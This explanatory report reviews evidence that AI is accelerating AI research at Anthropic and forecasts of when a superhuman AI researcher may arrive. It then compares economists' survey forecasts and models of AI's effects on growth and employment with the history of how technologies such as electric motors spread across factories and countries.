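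Much of the evidence comes from AI models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with otherwise steady progress, which one could still claim from public models alone. Anthropic finished training three of the internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Public test results can therefore lag months behind the date a capability is reached.

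Anthropic's own measure of automation also suggests that AI is taking over more of the company's research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

People still set the direction of research and make the important decisions, and AI agents often wait for them. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. Removing all of that waiting would make the sessions up to five times as fast, so further acceleration is plausible.

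METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also thought other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

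Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it took out most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts, saying the details could help other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. But METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

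Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity differs from the pace of a whole company. If the polls were accurate and AI had multiplied the overall pace by 1.7, each doubling of individual productivity would have raised the pace by only about 16%. Either the staff greatly overestimate their gains or something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits what those gains can achieve.

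A faster pace is good evidence that AI contributes to AI research, but it doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself. AI assistance could double the pace once and then have less and less effect, as it would if β were larger than λ. METR found that AI's contribution was growing, which makes further acceleration more likely. But Anthropic also kept adding computing power, so the data don't show what software improvements could achieve on their own.

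### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It calculated that AI's help was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

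They compared several ways of reaching a date:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
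| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic and several on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, near the bottom of METR's range, and 80% of it comes from AI, then AI has increased the pace by only about a quarter, and the case for such a large revision would be much weaker.

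The last method keeps only the runs that match the new figure, so it also assumes that the model was right and something unlikely happened. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If the model was wrong, the remaining runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They tried to find out why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusions.

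The forecast is still far from that of the LEAP experts, whose answers implied roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 on an easier test. The panel answered six months before METR's report, but only a very large change of opinion would close the gap.

### From a capable system to an approved drug

Even if the group is right, its milestones are dates for AI capabilities, and none refers to a particular country. In medicine, much can remain to be done after AI reaches such a milestone. Epoch AI's 2025 report on what AI may look like in 2030 extrapolates progress in several fields, including molecular biology, but treats the approval of new drugs as a slower process. An AI system might identify a promising molecule in days, but researchers would still have to test it in the laboratory, recruit patients and wait to see whether it is safe and effective.

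If AI finds a good drug candidate in 2028 and the trials and approval take eight years, patients in the first country to license the drug get it in 2036. If the AI system had arrived two years earlier, they would get it in 2034, but the lag would still be eight years. Shortening the lag would take faster trials or different rules, which the AI Futures milestones and METR's time horizons don't measure. Other countries might license the drug later, and their health services would still have to pay for it.

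## Economists' forecasts of growth and work

Knowing exactly when AI could do most jobs would not settle how it would affect output and employment, but public debate often merges the two questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people about each separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2030, and then how the American economy would fare in 2030 and 2050.

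### Five groups and three scenarios

The final sample has 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The paper usually combines the industry and policy groups into one group of 52 "AI experts". The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take an eight-hour survey, and 147 of them, or 3%, completed it. The 69 economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers by experience and region, which changed the main results little. Only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and 37% had published in one of the discipline's top five journals, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*,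 a summary of the paper, calls them "leading economists".

Respondents read three scenarios for the end of 2030, much like the slow, moderate and rapid ones in the LEAP survey:

- In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
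- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all paralegals and clerical workers, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

According to the instructions given to respondents, the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, and regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay adoption. AI counts as having an ability only once it can match people's current cost and reliability. The rapid scenario is therefore demanding, because it requires that machines able to replace most workers at no extra cost exist by 2030.

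On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The other groups' averages for the rapid scenario ranged from 12.6% for superforecasters to 18.1% for the public.

### Growth close to today's

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. "Overall" forecasts reflect everything the respondent expects, including the chance of each scenario. Growth rates are annual averages over the five years to the start of 2030 or 2050. Total factor productivity, the usual measure of technological progress, is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

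| United States | Latest figure given | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth of total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

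The surveyed economists' overall forecast of 2.5% growth is more optimistic than it looks. Official and private forecasters mostly expect American growth of 1.9% to 2.1% for 2025–2029, and the two long-run forecasts in the comparison give 1.3% and 1.6% for the late 2040s. An ageing population slows growth by reducing the share of people who work. The surveyed economists also expect that share to fall, so output can grow at 2.5% only if productivity grows faster.

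The difference in growth between scenarios also compounds over time. Output doubles in 28 years at 2.5% annual growth and in 20 years at 3.5%. Karger and colleagues calculate that by 2050 the American economy would be 25% larger on the rapid path than on the overall one. That gain would be about as big as all the growth since 2016, but far short of an industrial revolution. Growth was faster between 1951 and 1973, when it averaged about 4% a year.

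Respondents also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance of a worse outcome, and a high figure, with a 10% chance of a better one. The economists' median range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 0.4% to 5.0% overall and from 1.0% to 7.0% in the rapid scenario. The AI experts expected more, with a median of 5.3% in the rapid scenario and a range from 2.3% to 9.3%. No group's median came close to the growth that the 115% test requires, but a quarter of the AI experts, about a dozen people, set their high figure at 15.9% or above. They therefore saw at least a 10% chance that rapid progress would eventually bring growth of roughly the required size, though in one country.

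### Why the effects look small

Economists most often attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which they said took decades to raise measured productivity. One economist thought GDP would barely change by 2030 because "power plants and robots need to be built first." Respondents also expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset some of the gains. They expected shortages of chips and energy to limit how much AI anyone can run. In the rapid scenario, some also mentioned mass unemployment, social unrest or a catastrophe caused by AI, any of which could shrink the economy.

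Economists' forecasts of total factor productivity also involve two arguments about measurement. AI needs expensive data centres and power stations. If output rises because companies have installed far more capital, statisticians attribute the increase to the capital and record little gain in productivity. Companies also spend time and money retraining staff and redesigning procedures, and national accounts don't count the result as an investment. Measured productivity then stagnates at first, while costs rise and output doesn't, and jumps later when the new procedures pay off. Economists call this pattern a J-curve. AI's effects could therefore appear in the statistics some years after they begin.

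The survey's forecasts of AI-assisted work hours are its closest measure of deployment lag. Even if AI can outperform people at most tasks by the end of 2030, the median economist expects it to assist with only 62% of American work hours in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects 33%. Part of this shortfall may arise because the measure excludes work that AI has taken over completely. But the economists also expect most adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, so they evidently expect many hours of work that AI could do but doesn't.

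The survey's forecasting page displayed the historical data prominently. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have anchored on it, which would have pulled their forecasts towards past values.

### Leaving work without being unemployed

In the rapid scenario, the economists expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force (working or looking for work) by 2050, down from about 62% in early 2026. The annual figure has not been below 60% since the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs.

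Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part in this decline by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which participation still falls to 59.2% as the population ages. The difference is 4.2 percentage points, or about 11 million of 270 million American adults, which the paper rounds to 10 million. The estimate assumes that the two scenarios differ only in AI, but a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too.

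The median economist expects little change in unemployment, with a rate of 5% in 2050 overall and 6% in the rapid scenario. People who stop looking for work aren't officially counted as unemployed, so a large loss of jobs can leave the unemployment rate almost unchanged. One economist in the survey pointed out that the participation rate still counts someone who works one hour a week. If AI halved everyone's hours, participation could stay at 62%.

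The economists also predicted that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would by itself lower labour force participation by two percentage points by 2030. Some of the people who leave the labour force by 2050 might therefore do so by choice, because they have another income.

A few views differ greatly from the medians. In the economists' pooled forecasts for the rapid scenario, there was roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. One superforecaster gave a median of zero for that year, even without assuming rapid progress by 2030, because they expected AGI to have displaced everybody.

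### What do the forecasters disagree about?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the spread of all the economists' forecasts, measured as variance, into four parts:

| Source of the spread | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour-force participation, 2050 |
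|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the effects of a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the effects of AI at a given level of capability. The paper concludes that Cunningham was wrong.

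Disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress changes economists' growth forecasts more than disagreement about how likely it is. An economist at the lower quartile gives the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance, and one at the upper quartile gives it 20%. Growth to 2030 is only about one percentage point higher in that scenario than in the other two, so this difference changes expected growth by just 0.13 points. When economists assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points. The method can detect disagreement about how likely rapid progress is when it matters. In an example from the paper, two imaginary forecasters disagree about that likelihood and expect rapid AI to bring growth of 6% and 8%, against about 2% otherwise. Their disagreement about likelihood accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about effects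 accounts for 3%.

One weakness of the method is minor. Respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so the researchers had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. As a result, an economist who expects slow progress and another who expects moderate progress appear to disagree about AI's effects rather than its capability. But median growth differs by only 0.6 points between those two scenarios. Even though economists gave them widely varying probabilities, a rough calculation suggests that separating them would move about two of the 16.1 points to disagreement about capability.

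The 2050 results have a more serious problem, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and don't specify what AI learns to do in the following 20 years. Two economists may agree on the state of AI in 2030 while one expects it to stall and the other expects AGI in 2035. The calculation treats the resulting difference in their 2050 forecasts as disagreement about economics, which could explain some of the 39.7% figure for participation. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so some respondents may imagine machines that barely meet its description while others imagine far more capable ones. Karger and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the respondents' written explanations mostly describe similar machines, with faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

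The result therefore holds best for 2030 and for people like those surveyed, who on average expect even very capable AI to have moderate effects. The probability of rapid progress matters a great deal if someone believes it would bring growth of 30%, but the survey included few such people.

A second set of answers supports the narrower conclusion. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel a shorter version of the questions. The panel's economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, twice the 10% in the main survey, but their median forecast for growth to 2030 was the same, at 2.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that news about AI's abilities can change economists' views of the technology without changing their growth forecasts much.

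### Acemoglu's calculation

Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity, by contrast, often differ because their authors have different machines in mind. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treated the economy as a collection of tasks. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in total factor productivity is approximately the share of the economy those tasks represent multiplied by the average saving on them:

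productivity gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those that are profitable to automate × cost saving

Acemoglu put exposed tasks, meaning those that AI could automate or assist, at about 20% of the economy. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of them within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14, or 0.64%, over the decade. Karger and colleagues report his result as about 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over ten years.

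The second input looks like an estimate of slow adoption, so it is natural to blame the low result on it. The formula shows that this is only part of the explanation. The table changes one input at a time, keeping the earlier changes:

| Assumption | Exposed | Automated within ten years | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.64% | 0.06 points |
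| Companies automate every exposed task | 20% | 100% | 14% | 2.8% | 0.28 points |
| Twice as much work is exposed | 40% | 100% | 14% | 5.6% | 0.55 points |
| The saving rises to 35% | 40% | 100% | 35% | 14% | 1.3 points |

With complete adoption, the gain is more than four times as large but still under 0.3 points a year. It stays small because AI can't be used in most of the economy and cuts costs by only 14% where it is used. Even if AI were used for every task in the economy, that saving would raise productivity by 14% once, or about 1.3 points a year for ten years.

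A 14% cost saving is plausible for a tool that helps an employee write a report somewhat faster, but a machine that wrote the report alone for a few cents would save nearly the whole cost. Acemoglu was estimating what he considered realistic use in the near term, and he thought that most exposed tasks were of low value or that AI could not yet do them reliably. It would be a mistake to use his result as a forecast for AGI, which could do most work unaided. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out new products and any help AI gives to scientific research.

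### Higher estimates

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) estimated that AI could add between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, seven to nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure. Like Acemoglu, they based their estimate on tasks, using ratings of what GPT-4 could do with additional software built around it. Karger and colleagues say the range depends on how widely companies adopt AI and how many tasks are profitable to automate. The last two rows of the table use illustrative inputs to show how easily such changes produce numbers of this size.

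Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published two estimates. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) combined each industry's exposure to AI with a model of trade between industries, and found a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. A later OECD study estimated a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year, for ten years, in the countries most exposed to AI. It measured labour productivity, or output per unit of labour. This rises faster than total factor productivity when companies also invest in more equipment, so the upper end of the OECD range is less similar to that of the Aghion–Bunel range than it appears.

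The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, has estimates closer to Acemoglu's. It projected in 2025 that AI would make American output 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would otherwise be.

If the slow and rapid scenarios differ only in AI, the economists in the survey expect rapid progress to have an effect near the top of these estimates. They forecast total factor productivity growth 1.0 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one by 2030, within Aghion and Bunel's range, and 1.4 points higher by 2050, slightly above it. Their overall forecast for 2030 is only 0.2 points above the present rate, whereas growth rose by 0.65 points during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

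All the task-based estimates describe a one-off gain in productivity spread over some years. Once companies have automated the tasks they can, productivity stays higher but grows no faster than before. Aghion and Bunel noted that the boost to growth is likely to be temporary unless AI also automates the production of new ideas.

### The case for explosive growth

Economists who take very fast growth seriously start from that exception. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few workers to operate them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears, and twice as many machines produce twice as much.

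Growth then depends on how quickly the machines can pay for more machines:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output of a machine ÷ cost of a machine

Suppose machines do all the work in an economy that reinvests 30% of its output. If a machine costs as much as it produces in a year, the number of machines and total output both grow by 30% a year, ignoring wear. If a machine costs as much as it produces in three years, they grow by 10%. So full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth, which depends heavily on the price of the machines.

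If machines also automate research, they keep inventing better and cheaper machines, and the growth rate itself rises. In some of these models, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This is impossible, so something the models omit must limit growth first. In a 2024 model of an economy after AGI, Korinek found that growth could exceed 18% a year while wages collapsed unless governments redistributed income.

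Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2024) reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth from AI. They put the chance of such growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. The overall chance is lower because developers may not build such AI. They were unsure mainly because regulation, physical limits or difficulty in controlling AI could each hold growth back.

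These theories and Acemoglu's estimate are easier to reconcile than they appear from their numbers. Karger and colleagues observe that Acemoglu largely agrees with Trammell and Korinek about the mechanisms but applies them to a very different kind of AI. Cunningham seems to be right about this comparison, even though the survey found the opposite among its respondents.

### Bottlenecks

The main economic objection to explosive growth is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest of the economy. Farming is the usual example. When machines made food cheap, households spent a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements in farming added little to overall growth. Spending moved to services such as nursing and teaching, where productivity rises slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Filippucci, Gal and Schief concluded that it could limit the gains from AI.

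A simple case shows how strong the limit is. Assume that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, so no task can replace another. If AI does 20% of the work for free, and the people and equipment used for it move to the remaining tasks, the economy can produce 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as much as before.

| Share of work that becomes free | Output compared with before | Added growth if this takes ten years | Added growth if this takes 30 years |
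|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2.3% a year | 0.7% a year |
| 50% | 2 times | 7.2% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 75% | 4 times | 14.9% a year | 4.7% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 25.9% a year | 8.0% a year |

The first row supports the objection. If machines did a fifth of all work at no cost, far more than Acemoglu assumed, growth would rise noticeably for a decade, and then the boost would end. The lower rows support the reply that a bottleneck limits how large the economy can become, but growth can still be explosive on the way there if AI takes over most tasks quickly. Automating three quarters of all work within ten years would add almost 15% a year, even if people still did the remaining quarter.

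The reply depends on displaced workers being able to do the work that remains. An accountant can't become a surgeon in a few months, and extra people can't speed up some of the remaining limits. Concrete takes time to set, a clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover or relapse, and a new power line needs permits. Physical work is another likely bottleneck while robots lag behind software. But consumers can often switch to products that need less of whatever is scarce, so the assumption of fixed proportions is too pessimistic.

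By the same arithmetic, the surveyed economists are cautious. Their productivity growth forecasts for 2025 to 2050 average about 1.2 points a year higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In the fixed-proportions case, productivity would grow that much faster if AI made about a quarter of all work free over 25 years. But in the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at the same cost as human work today, so missing capabilities can't explain most of the difference. The economists must be assuming that companies will leave a great deal of possible automation undone for decades, or that physical limits, politics and unrest will absorb much of the gain. Some of the gap arises because AI that costs as much as people isn't free, although it would presumably become much cheaper between 2030 and 2050.

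The case for this caution depends largely on how fast companies adopt technology that already works. The economists' analogies with electricity and computers are evidence about the speed of adoption, which theories of explosive growth mostly leave out. The GATE model, for instance, links investment to automation but does not model delays such as a hospital's approval procedures.

### Whose growth?

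Almost all these estimates are for rich countries, and most are for the United States alone. Karger and colleagues asked only about the United States. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton group also made their estimates for the American economy, and Aghion and Bunel relied on task ratings from an American catalogue of occupations. The OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year applies to countries with high exposure to AI. Trammell and Korinek's theory is not specific to any country, but it assumes an economy that can build or buy the machines.

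A forecast of American growth is a poor guide to world growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates, so if rapid AI progress raised American growth from 2.5% to 3.5% and changed nothing elsewhere, world growth would rise by about a quarter of a percentage point. Some of the benefit would spread through trade and cheaper technology, but AI progress could also harm other countries. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI may concentrate profits in the most developed economies and make it harder for poorer countries to grow quickly by the routes they used in the twentieth century.

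## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Electricity in American factories is the best-known example of a long deployment lag among the technologies economists compare with AI. Economists also have data, covering dozens of technologies over two centuries, on how long different countries waited for each invention and how much they then used it.

### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David (1990) compared computers with the dynamo when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. He thought an observer in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity driving American factory machinery, and they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

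The first electric motors changed little inside the factory, as Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires*. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. The system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or factory. Owners who bought motors in the 1880s and early 1890s mostly used them to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

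Later, manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that individual motors removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and managers could change one department without shutting down the rest. Devine considers the resulting gains in output more important than the energy saved.

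For about three decades before this redesign became common, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

According to David and Wright, factories electrified slowly mainly because replacing a plant that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose an owner has already paid for a steam plant that costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric plant would cost $70,000 a year to run, plus $40,000 a year to pay off its construction. Someone building from scratch should choose electricity, because a new steam plant would have construction costs too. But the existing owner would pay $110,000 a year to save $100,000, so they keep the old plant until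 it wears out.

These costs changed after about 1914. Larger power stations and regional networks made electricity cheaper. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. If cheaper power and higher wages bring the yearly running cost to $65,000 for the electric plant and $115,000 for the steam plant, the owner rebuilds, because doing so costs $105,000 and saves $115,000.

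The delay therefore depended on prices, wages and investment as well as on the time managers needed to learn a new technology. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the 1920s surge, so it is risky to treat electrification's forty years as the normal lag for any major invention. David (1989) had warned that the analogy between computers and electricity has many limitations if taken very literally. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the comparison against sceptics who think the two technologies spread quite differently.

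### When inventions reached other countries

The standard estimates of how long countries take to adopt new technology come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). The paper covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, spanning transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

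Comin and Hobijn inferred these adoption lags from the way use of each technology grew. In their model, a country gains a great deal from the first versions of a technology and less from each later one, so use rises steeply at first and then settles into a steady trend. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give an equation of this kind:

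log of use = *b*₁ + *b*₂ × year + *b*₃ × ln(years since invention − adoption lag)

If a technology was invented in 1900, a country that adopted it after 10 years had used it for 40 years by 1950, so the logarithm in the last term was growing by about 0.025 a year. In a country that adopted it after 40 years and had used it for 10, the logarithm was growing by about 0.1 a year, and that growth was slowing quickly. The arrival date can therefore be inferred from the bend in the curve. Heavier use means a higher *b*₁, which lifts the whole curve without bending it, so the method can separate early arrival from heavy use.

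Adoption lags vary widely around the average. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), put the average lag at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39. The method gave precise and plausible estimates for only about two thirds of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation and differences between countries 18%. Forecasts of AI based on this history will therefore differ greatly depending on which technology the forecaster thinks AI resembles.

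The 45-year figure measures the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. This differs from both lags in AI's path to worldwide use. Subtracting a rich country's adoption lag from a poor country's gives a country lag, but only for arrival.

Adoption lags have also become much shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster throughout the two centuries. Fink and colleagues extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. Some of this fall could be an artefact, because nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for a 20-year-old technology. Still, according to Comin (2016), mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries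 within a few years of each other, whereas steamships took far longer to reach countries outside the West.

### Early arrival, light use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) covers 25 major technologies in 139 countries. It found that newer technologies reached poorer countries with shorter delays, narrowing their lag behind rich countries, but that the gap in intensity of use widened. For a worldwide forecast of AI, the lag between countries may therefore depend more on how much poorer countries use AI than on when it reaches them.

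In their model, the late arrival of technologies explains a significant part of the widening income gap between countries in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the widening in the twentieth. An earlier working paper by Comin and Mestieri attributed 80% of the divergence in incomes since 1820 to these two patterns together. The published abstract doesn't include that figure.

Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies, on average, 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Their method adjusts for differences in income, so the gap in use per person is probably wider. They find early signs that the gap is narrowing for post-2000 technologies, but these technologies are still new, and the gap could widen as rich countries find more uses for them.

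Earlier work gives some support to the optimistic view. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' levels of use for a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. This is compatible with intensity diverging from one technology to the next, because countries can catch up on each technology while newer ones start or settle with a larger gap. The same countries tend to lead in every technology, so AI is unlikely to change the order much.

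In a global forecast, the date when AI reaches the whole world can therefore mean at least two things: when every country has AI, or when poorer countries use it as much as rich ones. Suppose AI arrives everywhere in 2030 and eventually assists with 60% of work hours in rich countries. If poorer countries settle at 53% of that level, AI will assist with about 32% of their work hours. They will have had AI since 2030 but will never reach the rich-country level unless something raises their use.

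The length of the lag also depends on how use is measured. Fink and colleagues say that in 1994 Vietnam had as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1980, a lag of 14 years. However, the title of their chart refers to computers relative to GDP. If the title is right, the lag per person could be much longer, because a poor country needs far fewer computers per person to match a rich one relative to GDP.

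### The S-shaped curve

Within one country, the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology often follows an S-shape. It rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as only the most reluctant remain. Zvi Griliches fitted such curves to American farmers' use of hybrid maize in 1957, and economists have used them since. The usual version is the logistic curve:

*a*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

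Here *a* is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year *t*, *t*₀ is the year in which half have done so, and *k* sets the speed. Adoption is 10% when exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 ÷ *k* years before *t*₀, and it reaches 90% the same number of years after *t*₀. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2 × ln 9 ÷ *k*, or about 4.4 ÷ *k*, years. If that takes 10 years, *k* is 0.44, and if it takes 30 years, *k* is 0.15.

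The table compares the two for an AI capability that first exists in 2030 and reaches 10% adoption in 2032 in both cases.

| Year | Adoption with a 10-year spread | Adoption with a 30-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 10% | 10% |
| 2035 | 29% | 15% |
| 2040 | 79% | 26% |
| 2045 | 97% | 43% |
| 2050 | Over 99% | 61% |
| 2062 | Over 99% | 90% |

The curves reach 90% in 2042 and 2062. That 20-year difference is larger than the eight-year gap between the latest AI Impacts survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (2042) and the LEAP experts' conditional median for AGI (2050). A forecast of when most firms will use AI therefore depends at least as much on *k* as on the capability date.

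Electric motors followed the slower curve closely. Their share rose from 5% in 1899 to 50% in 1919, which implies a *k* of about 0.15 and a 30-year spread. Continuing that curve gives 81% in 1929, and Devine puts the actual share at about 78%.

Economists explain the S-shape in several ways. In one group of models, firms learn from earlier adopters, so adoption speeds up as news of good results spreads. In another, firms differ in size, skills or costs, and each adopts once the technology is worth its price. Information about AI already travels fast, but if firms are mostly waiting for lower prices or better reliability, adoption will depend more on how soon developers deliver these than on how fast information spreads.

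The formula also assumes that everyone who could adopt eventually will. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of how AI could affect the economy, puts a ceiling on adoption. In its central case, AI can do 60% of tasks, but firms automate only 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks, because checking the work, integrating the system and settling liability all have costs. The formula also counts a firm that uses AI once a month the same as one that has rebuilt itself around it. Comin and colleagues found that technologies don't follow a logistic path when the data include how intensively they are used.

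### Decades or years?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, held back by safety requirements, organisations and how quickly people adapt. Sarma and colleagues place them among the "economic skeptics", who may accept an early date for AGI but don't expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later.

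Sarma and colleagues describe a slow-diffusion position, which holds that better AI doesn't remove most of the obstacles to adoption. Regulators still have to approve its use, someone has to accept liability for its mistakes, and firms have to reorganise. Workers and voters may also resist. On this view, chatbot sign-ups are a poor measure of how deeply an economy has absorbed AI.

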